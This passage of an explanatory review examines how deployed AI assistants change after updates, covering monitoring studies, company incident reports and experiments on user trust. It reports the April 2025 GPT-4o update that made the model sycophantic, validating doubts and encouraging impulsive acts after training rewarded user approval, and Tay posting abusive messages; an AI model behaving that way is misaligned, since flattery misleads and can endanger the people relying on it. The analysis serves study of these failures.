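The size of the reversal is less certain. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative, a smaller imbalance than GPT-5 found. Long conversations may also magnify a modest change, because each reply affects what the simulated user writes next. The change was presumably an improvement for vulnerable people, but if a researcher had published the August result under that model's name, the result would no longer describe the model with that name.

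Kirgis and colleagues also found that API tests could not replace tests in the chat window. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the differences were much smaller and in the opposite direction.

Answers can also change over time on one route but not the other. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, researchers repeatedly asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to assess a pseudo-scientific claim.

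In this 2026 study, the API's answers endorsed the claim throughout, with a steady score of 75. The web version's answers had also endorsed it strongly, but three months later, in February 2026, they scored 0 in 13 of 15 runs, under the same model identifier as the API. Anyone monitoring only the API would have missed this change.

Someone observing a chatbot through its chat window usually can't tell which version is answering. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matches chat products to API models using documentation, public release information and the names on screen. It describes these matches as approximate because providers don't generally reveal the exact version behind each response.

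### Dates without causes

Outside observers can often date a change to within a day, but they can rarely identify its cause. A new model, an edited system prompt, a different routing rule or a shorter reasoning setting can all produce the same sudden change in answers. When observers did find an explanation, as with GPT-4o in October 2024 and Mistral in September 2026, they found it in what the company had published or changed on screen.

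Without information about why a chatbot's answers changed, people tend to look for a cause in the news. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and recorded refusals. The correct response to a fixed passage never changes, so this is a good way to rule out changes in the world as the reason for a different response. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 began refusing more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject.

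Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, report that the abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. They think such shifts may reflect company policy but acknowledge that the data cannot prove this. Chance is another possibility, because a system that tracks 52 topic categories across several models will sometimes record a jump in one of them, and almost any jump will occur close to some political event.

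Researchers also can't go back and collect answers they missed. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-4, but nobody can now ask a new question of Opus 5 as it was on 15 September 2026. Metaxa and Engler therefore want monitoring to run continuously, before anyone knows which questions will matter. Continuous monitoring is expensive, though. Cen and colleagues spent more than $33,000 on less than four months of questions.

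These studies provide even less evidence about whether an assistant changed because it learned from its users. Most of them deliberately excluded personal memory. Vasilyev used temporary chats, as Kirgis and colleagues did for their chat-window tests, and API requests normally carry no history from a person's ChatGPT account. Excluding memory made the answers comparable across dates, but it also removed one of the main ways an assistant comes to treat users differently. An outsider could study that kind of learning by giving two new accounts different histories and asking both the same questions on the same day.

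Learning from users collectively, as when OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on signals from use, is harder to isolate because from outside it looks like any other update. Measuring the effect of those signals would require comparing versions trained with and without them, and normally only the provider has both.

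## What companies have reported about assistants that changed in use

Some providers have published accounts of how a live assistant changed. A company can often name a cause that outsiders could only guess at, because it has the training records and server logs. But it chooses which cases to publish and which figures to include, and it has little reason to write about an update that made a few answers slightly worse. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how an assistant can change, but not of how often this happens.

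### How Alexa learned from people who tried again

People who get a bad answer often repeat the request in different words. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon used those second attempts to correct the first. In its example, a customer asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to play the band Imagine Dragons, but the speech recognition transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons". Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some say the name more clearly and get the band. Once enough customers have corrected the request this way, the system starts replacing "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons".

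Amazon found these replacements in three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers:

1. A program divided each customer's requests into sessions, using gaps of more than 45 seconds as the boundaries.
2. It replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, which consisted of a subject area, an intent and details such as an album name. Different wordings with the same interpretation then counted as one request.
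3. It marked a session as a failure if the customer ended it by saying "stop" or gave up after Alexa could not help. It marked all other sessions as successes.
4. For each interpretation, it counted what customers did next and estimated their chance of eventually succeeding by way of each alternative.
5. If an alternative had a better chance of success than the original, it stored the alternative as a replacement.

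The fourth step uses an absorbing Markov chain, a model of moves between states that ends on reaching a state with no way out, in this case success or failure. The researchers illustrate it with three customers trying to play the album "Despicable Me". One failing interpretation came up four times. Once the customer's next attempt got the same interpretation, once the customer gave up, and twice the customer tried something else that led to the album. If x is the chance of eventually reaching the album from the failing interpretation, then:

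x = ¼x + ½, so x = ⅔

The term ¼x accounts for a customer who returns to the starting point. The failing interpretation had never succeeded directly, so a two-thirds chance of success is an improvement, and the system would request the album instead. In practice, Amazon set a minimum higher than three customers.

Alexa looked up each request in a table of replacement wordings before trying to interpret it. A program updated the table daily, so the answer to a familiar request could change because of what other customers had said the day before, even though nobody had added an intent or retrained the classifier. The system didn't ask customers to confirm the new wording because the researchers considered an extra question annoying in itself.

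Human reviewers checked 5,679 of the rewritten requests and judged 93.4% accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting requests cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30% on average compared with leaving them alone. A separate model used the customer's words, Alexa's reply and the context to estimate which responses were defective, so it may have missed a wrong song that the customer let play.

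Three months after release, the replacements that significantly improved results outnumbered those that worsened them by 11.8 to 1. One harmful replacement turned "play happier by d. j. marshmello" into "play happier", which raised the predicted rate of problems from 31% to 61%. Another changed a request for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". The newer album had probably been unavailable when the system collected its data, so people had settled for the older one. Once the newer album arrived, the replacement would have kept sending people to the wrong one.

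To catch such cases, a second program compared problem rates with and without each replacement every four hours and removed any that raised the rate. The researchers estimated that 6.4% of the distinct replacements in use were bad and that the check removed only 12.9% of these. About a quarter of the removed replacements that reviewers examined had been fine. The researchers expected better figures if they weighted each replacement by how often people used it, presumably because common requests provide evidence sooner.

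Even with more data, the method would still learn what most people want from a phrase. The researchers acknowledge that a replacement can help the majority while making results worse for everyone else. A customer who wants an obscure song with a name like a famous one may find it harder to get after Alexa has learned from other people.

### Users who adapt to the assistant

Users also learn to ask only for what works, and Doran and Dahl warn of a feedback loop when developers train the assistant on those requests. The training data increasingly consist of requests the assistant already handles, and developers don't see the ones people have stopped making.

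Alexa's method partly has this problem, because it can only copy a wording that works if some customers find one. Otherwise, the logs contain only failures. But the method also reduces how much people have to adapt. Customers who say "Don't ever play that song again" no longer need to learn Alexa's command, "Thumbs down this song". Doran and Dahl recommend that developers also have people test selected kinds of request, such as those with negations or comparisons, instead of relying only on what users happen to say.

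Some users deliberately try to teach an assistant to behave badly. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Some of those posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user dictated, so Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Amazon's requirement for a minimum number of customers would have made it harder for a few people to change Alexa's behaviour this way.

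### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

An assistant can also learn bad habits from users who mean no harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides praising people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Infobae (2026) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication.

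OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the April update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals covered whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and trained the model on fresher data.

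Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total rewards are:

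honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.66. At 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two score equally at a weight of one-third, so a modest change in weight can reverse which kind of reply the training encourages.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The company ran the model on standard sets of questions and then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

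The A/B test also had a weakness: OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test, whether or not its answers were better. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that it had not rewarded in training.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI had not announced the update in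 advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability, deception or false statements block a release, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

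OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. It also didn't blame the episode on that signal alone. It thought memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in replies flagged for their content. The company had intended only to improve the length of the model's responses.

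### Retraining several times a day

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described a much faster cycle in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a person writes code, and at the time it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a new version, recorded which suggestions programmers accepted, and trained the next version on the results. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

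Cursor released new versions frequently because its training method needs reactions to suggestions from the model it is currently training. Reactions to an older version become less useful as the model changes.

Cursor illustrated the training with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 points if a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if they reject it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

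0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it makes a suggestion only if that suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

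These figures don't show whether some people lost suggestions they had relied on. Acceptance is also an early measure of quality, because a programmer may find a mistake in accepted code an hour later. But frequent retraining is less risky here than in many assistants, because the programmer sees each suggestion before using it and a bad one usually wastes only a moment. A help desk agent that opens tickets or unlocks accounts would need stronger checks, since its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

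### Worse answers without new learning

An assistant can also get worse because of a fault in the machines that run it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. None of them involved learning from users or retraining the model.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. At the end of August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a person who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters. The third, in software that translates the model's calculations for a particular kind of processor, sometimes discarded the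 most probable next token.

The routing bug affected some people more than others because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the same person's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One programmer could have gotten poor answers from Claude all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period, far more than one would expect from the 0.8% figure for requests.

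Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where Claude had gone wrong. The overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints look inconsistent. This is a reason not to dismiss users' reports just because they conflict with each other or with a provider's tests.

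Anthropic also said that it does not intentionally lower quality because of demand, server load or the time of day, according to the technology blog flowhat (2026). Outsiders can't check this, because a deliberate reduction and an accidental one could produce the same answers. The question came up again in April 2026, when users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. One user reported on the software site GitHub that the apparent decline had broken automated processes a business relied on.

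According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Anthropic published another account on 23 April 2026, this time about complaints over Claude Code. Three weeks later, the head of Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent, acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. Both companies made their statements only after people had complained.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's team, investigating earlier complaints about Codex, had found no large problem that could explain a steady decline. The team instead blamed several smaller faults together with gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which were encouraged by new features such as compaction, which lets long conversations continue. The shifts were probably at least partly in how programmers used Codex, since people are likely to attempt longer sessions once a feature makes them possible. If so,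 some users may have thought the model had declined when they had started using it under harder conditions.

### Shorter answers and more errors from GPT-6 Luna

Companies sometimes release an update knowing that, as a side effect, it makes some answers worse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 Luna became the model for ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in a rollout announced on 7 October 2026. On 29 October, OpenAI updated the model to give shorter and less flattering replies. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a technical addendum on the update. Infobae reported from the addendum that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures OpenAI used.

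OpenAI showed those error rates only in a chart, but it gave exact scores for its health tests. The main one, HealthBench, scores answers to health questions out of 100.

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
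| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the fall in the main HealthBench score. Answers became about 12% shorter, which leaves less room for useful information, but OpenAI adjusts that score for length. Chance also probably doesn't explain the drop of about three points on MentalHealthBench. OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version, and if the old version's was similar, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The smallest drop, 0.8 points on HealthBench Professional, is much weaker evidence of a change.

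Infobae cites Mixed, a site that covers AI, which pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the flattery had decreased. The public therefore has figures for the update's drawbacks and for its shorter answers, but not for the reduction in flattery, which was its main intended benefit.

The 29 October version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, so whether the update looks like a decline also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Someone returning to ChatGPT after the summer would have found it more accurate on average, while someone who started using it in mid-October would have found it less accurate.

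Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans normally used a different model, GPT-6 Sol, and got the updated Luna only after reaching their message limit. A subscriber who asked the same health question in the morning and again after reaching the limit that day could therefore have received answers from two models. Different products can also use different versions of a model under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's ordinary chats received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on 6 August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions.

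### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 some users complained that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, had got worse since its release. No one seems to have published a test that gave Astra the same requests before and after the supposed decline, so the complaints remain unconfirmed. The experience with Claude in 2025 is a reason to take them seriously, but the Codex investigation showed that users can notice a real difference and still be wrong about its cause.

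Astra's published scores changed that month, but those changes don't settle the question. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed within hours. One was the rate at which Astra made things up, first published as 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance, and that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run.

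On 22 September OpenAI (2026) also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. Anyone who compared the old and new scores could have wrongly concluded that the model had changed.

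## Experiments and field studies on trust after a change

Complaints about an assistant show that some users are unhappy with it, but not whether they have stopped following its answers. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, an attitude usually measured with a questionnaire, from reliance, which is what people do with the answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, measured both. Participants rated their general trust in chatbots on a seven-point scale, and the researchers recorded whether each person chose the same answer as the chatbot.

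Trust and reliance can differ. A support agent may distrust an assistant but follow it because she has no time to look things up. A colleague may trust it but check every answer because a mistake would be expensive. Reliance is well calibrated when people follow the assistant where it is right and check or overrule it where it is wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table gives the share of answers that participants agreed with:

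| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. An update that makes an assistant explain itself more could therefore lead people to rely on it more, even if it is no more accurate.

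In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts. Across 47 repeated tasks, participants' confidence in their answers rose 19 times and fell eight times, but the answers changed only three times. A survey after an update might likewise show that people feel differently even though they still make the same decisions.

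### A more accurate partner that made results worse

Bansal and colleagues built a game to measure how an update affects people who have learned an assistant's weak spots. Players labeled 150 objects, one at a time, as defective or not defective. An AI partner called Marvin recommended a label for each. The player could accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The game showed the reward after every decision. It generated the true labels at random, so players could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to do the task themselves.

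Marvin's errors followed a rule, which the researchers call an error boundary. For example, it might fail on objects that were both blue and square. If p is the chance that Marvin is right about a particular kind of object, the expected reward for accepting its advice, in cents, is:

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16

Accepting Marvin's recommendation therefore pays on average only when p, the chance that Marvin is right, is above 0.8. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time overall, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average, the same as a player who always computed. To earn more, players had to learn which cases Marvin got wrong.

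After the 75th object, three groups of players each got a different update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The first group's update left the error boundary unchanged. The second group got a compatible update that narrowed the boundary, for example from errors on all blue squares to errors on only small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. The third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin got some objects wrong that it used to get right. The researchers also measured how players did with no update.

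Compatible updates improved the results. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate but left players worse off than no update, because they had to learn a new boundary. Their performance fell after this update and then levelled off again.

The payoffs explain much of this. The next table shows expected earnings per object in cents, calculated from the published rewards rather than measured in the experiment. It assumes the worst kind of incompatible update, in which all of Marvin's errors are new.

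| What the player does | No update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps avoiding the old weak spots | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows exactly where Marvin now fails | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A player who had never learned Marvin's weak spots gains from either update. A player who had learned them well and keeps using that knowledge loses nearly everything after the incompatible update. A player who learns the new boundary gains only 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong recommendation while learning costs 16 cents, which is more than that gain.

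The incompatible update might have been worthwhile if the penalty for mistakes had been smaller or the game had been longer. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. But players learned immediately whether they had been right, which people in most jobs do not. An operator may not discover for days that a ticket went to the wrong team, and until then she has no reason to revise her mental model.

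### Switches that nobody announced

The players in that game could see their rewards fall. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a change of model without feedback on their performance. The study used face recognition, not conversation. Participants looked at a portrait from the American Civil War and searched for other photographs of the same person in a list of candidates that a model had retrieved.

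In the online experiment, 252 people did eight searches each. For every search, the software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether they had used the same model as in the previous search. They had strong clues, because the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one only 20, and the screen showed both counts during the comparison. For some participants, the researchers also slowed one of the models, making the delay 12 seconds instead of three to five.

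Participants were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would give. They reported a switch in 57% of the comparisons that had one and in 62% of those that didn't, so their reports were almost useless as evidence of a switch.

Neither the number of results nor the delay significantly affected these judgments. Perceived accuracy did, although Mohanty and colleagues describe the direction of its effect inconsistently, once as raising the odds of detecting a switch and once as lowering them. On a scale from −100 to 100, each photograph that a participant judged to be a different view of the same person raised the model's perceived accuracy by about 24 points, and each one judged to be a different person lowered it by about seven. Almost every search used a new portrait, and some portraits had no match in the database, so participants could easily have mistaken a difficult portrait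 for a worse model. Harder sessions may have misled some Codex users in the same way.

With the newer model, people spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results. Believing that the model had switched made little difference; participants who believed this scrolled through about two more results but spent no more time searching.

The benefit to users may have been larger than the researchers thought. Participants found 62.6% of the correct matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, which Mohanty and colleagues call a marginal improvement. But these percentages count only the matches the model had listed. In a separate test, the new model retrieved 76% of all matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that people would find roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old, so they could have benefited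 considerably from an update they could not detect.

Eight searches with an unfamiliar tool are a weak test of what regular users would notice, so for their second study the researchers recruited ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits. In April 2023 the site had added the new model beside the old one, with a button for switching between them. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed.

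Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Several users found the old model's long lists exhausting, but one enjoyed the chance of finding a match far down the page. A more accurate update would have made the tool less appealing to that user.

The diaries were full of folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works. Two users thought the old model focused on hats. One thought the new model focused on facial hair, and another on the eyes and the shape of the nose. One concluded that it could read words on the photographs. Two users found the old model slower, probably because its lists were longer, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Ten enthusiasts can't represent users in general, but they had known the old model for some time, and the label "new" did not give them a shared or accurate understanding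 of the change.

### Spotting a worse version

People have particular reason to expect improvement when an update responds to their own corrections. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a simple program that moved around a grid. The program earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for collecting red balls, for entering lava and for each step.

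In each of five rounds, participants watched the program, marked the moves they disagreed with and gave the moves they preferred. The software then selected whichever of several previously trained versions best matched all their corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the program better or worse.

One group received only a notice that the program had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and could reject the new one. One saw them on the grid its members had just corrected, another on a randomly chosen grid, and the last on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

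In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the program's score on the corrected grid, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 grids. A correction that fixed one situation could therefore make the program worse in others.

When the new version was worse on average, participants rejected it 42.0% of the time if they saw it on the corrected grid and 72.7% of the time if they saw it on the grid with the largest difference. Solomon and colleagues attribute the failures to reject it partly to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Another explanation is that the new version was often better on the corrected grid, so participants kept the worse program even though they judged what they saw correctly. A worker who corrects the help desk assistant and then repeats her question is in the same position, because she sees the corrected answer but not the other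 answers that got worse.

Participants were no more satisfied with the more useful comparison. Average satisfaction was 4.98 out of 7 for the corrected grid and 4.90 for the grid with the largest difference. The corrected grid even scored higher for showing how participants' feedback had changed the program. A company that chose between the two grids by asking users which they liked might have picked the one that hid more regressions.

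At the end, participants chose whether they or the program would play a round for a bonus. Among those who had seen the largest differences, people who let the program play had better programs than people who played themselves, a sign of calibrated reliance. The other groups showed no such gap.

The method was easy to apply here because a fixed formula scored every grid. A company can find requests that the old and new versions of its assistant answer differently, but someone still has to decide which answer is better.

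### Contradictions that users can see

People react more strongly when they see an assistant contradict itself. In the ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues, one participant went against ChatGPT's answer after noticing inconsistencies and said, "I don't trust it as much." Another asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. The inconsistency helped this participant because it prompted a check that a consistent wrong answer might not have.

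In the larger experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

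A fall of nearly 14 percentage points is substantial, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the contradictions arose naturally in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers. The contradictions also appeared within a single reply, whereas an update produces differences between replies that may be weeks apart.

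Losing some trust in an assistant that gives two answers to one question is reasonable. If it answers "yes" and then "no" and the facts haven't changed, one of the answers is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, but how much that should reassure them depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If its errors occur independently from run to run, the chance that two matching answers are right is:

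0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If an assistant is right 80% of the time and makes the same errors every time, two matching answers are also right only 80% of the time. Removing variation between runs could therefore make an assistant seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

### Factory workers who teach their assistant

At work, people may have to accept changing answers if they want an assistant that learns. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating CLAICA* (Kernan Freire, Niforatos and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for detergent factories that passes knowledge from experienced workers to others. A worker who has fixed a fault can report its symptoms, cause and solution, and CLAICA stores the report for the next person who describes a similar problem.

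CLAICA's answers can change without developers changing anything. When someone asks for machine settings, it recommends the highest-rated ones for the current product. Workers rate settings from 1 to 5, and a single rating of 1 withdraws a setting until a manager reviews it. This protects people from dangerous advice, but it lets one worker withdraw a setting that colleagues on another shift use every day.

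Before building the prototype, the researchers interviewed 15 factory employees, including six machine operators. Shift leaders thought that even expert operators could benefit from suggestions. The operators disagreed. They were proud of not needing instructions themselves, though they thought novices might benefit from up-to-date ones. Expert operators may therefore be the least likely to ask the system questions, even though they are the best able to recognise a bad answer.

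In a later test, 83 people used CLAICA for eight tasks, such as finding instructions or sharing machine settings. Only 12 worked in factories, and most of the others were students and researchers. Of the 148 written comments, 34 were about CLAICA's failure to understand different phrasings. Seven participants worried about how CLAICA would keep its knowledge accurate and choose the best recommendation as that knowledge grew.

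The factory employees gave CLAICA an average usability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 49 from the other participants, even though they took longer to complete the tasks. They may have favoured a tool designed to help them and their colleagues, or compared it with worse software at work.

People who had watched a five-minute training video gave CLAICA lower usability scores than people who hadn't (45 versus 60), and did not complete significantly more tasks. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that the video may have raised expectations that CLAICA didn't meet. But the two groups took part at different times and places, so the video may not have caused the difference. The test also can't show how trust develops as CLAICA learns, because each person used it in only one session and did not act on its advice.

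In *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less*, Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2022) studied who should adapt when an assistant and a worker use different words for the same thing. They showed 26 manufacturing workers screenshots of conversations from their own type of factory. In each, the assistant failed to recognise a term and offered two alternatives, and the user picked the right one. Depending on the conversation, the assistant then promised to learn the user's phrase, asked the user to adopt its term, or did both.

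Workers compared the endings in pairs. They had an estimated 61.3% chance of preferring shared learning to learning the term on their own, and a 60.7% chance of preferring that the assistant learn it for them. The estimated chance of preferring shared learning to leaving it all to the assistant was 50.6%, which is almost even.

These results are much less certain than the paper suggests. Foosherian and colleagues report all three differences as highly significant, including the near-even split, which is impossible with 26 people. Even a 61% preference means only about 16 workers against 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time if workers had no preference. The study only weakly suggests that workers would rather not do all the adapting.

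The arrangement that workers seemed to like also has a drawback that the screenshots could not show. If the assistant learns one worker's phrase, the new training data may change how it interprets a colleague who uses the same phrase for another machine. The researchers recognise that such data can introduce conflicts and recommend checking it before use. A worker who instead learns the assistant's term avoids that risk to colleagues but depends on the term keeping its meaning after the next update.

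### Why people punish some changes and miss others

Kim and colleagues' participants lost trust over contradictions, whereas those in the face recognition experiment could not tell when the entire model had changed. This is probably because contradictions are easier to notice. People can see a contradiction directly, whether it is within one reply or between two replies to the same question a minute apart. To notice a change of model from two searches for different people, they have to separate the model's performance from the difficulty of each search.

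Solomon and colleagues' result supports this explanation. Their participants were much better at rejecting a worse version when the software showed them a situation where the two versions differed most. Most of them could evidently recognise a regression but, without help, were not looking at the situations that would reveal it.

Trust can therefore fall even when the assistant hasn't changed. For example, if it gives the factory worker two different but equally correct procedures in a row, she may trust it less and rely on it too little. She may also keep trusting it after its answer to a question gets worse, and so rely on it too much, if she asks that question so rarely that she has forgotten the old answer.

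None of these studies followed people who use a conversational assistant at work through an unannounced update. A company could do this by updating the assistant for a random half of its staff and leaving the rest on the old version. It would need to record trust, whether people followed each answer, and whether the answer was right. The most informative requests would be those that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong, since they would show how many wrong answers people accept before they stop relying on the assistant for that task.

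## Training and testing methods that protect old answers

Developers can prevent many regressions before an update reaches users, either by changing how they train the new version or by testing each change and rejecting those that break too much.

### Penalising new errors

In ordinary training, a model's loss on an example is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and training adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. Bansal and colleagues add their penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance, to this loss:

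total loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss. D equals L on examples the old model got right and zero on the others, and λ sets the weight on new errors. With λ = 2, an example the old model got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong.

Under ordinary training, the classifier that predicted deaths in hospital had the lowest compatibility score, 0.40. The researchers had trained its old version on 200 examples and its new one on 5,000, which raised performance from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raising λ improved compatibility on all three prediction tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly with the first increases, but it could fall much more when compatibility was pushed close to its maximum.

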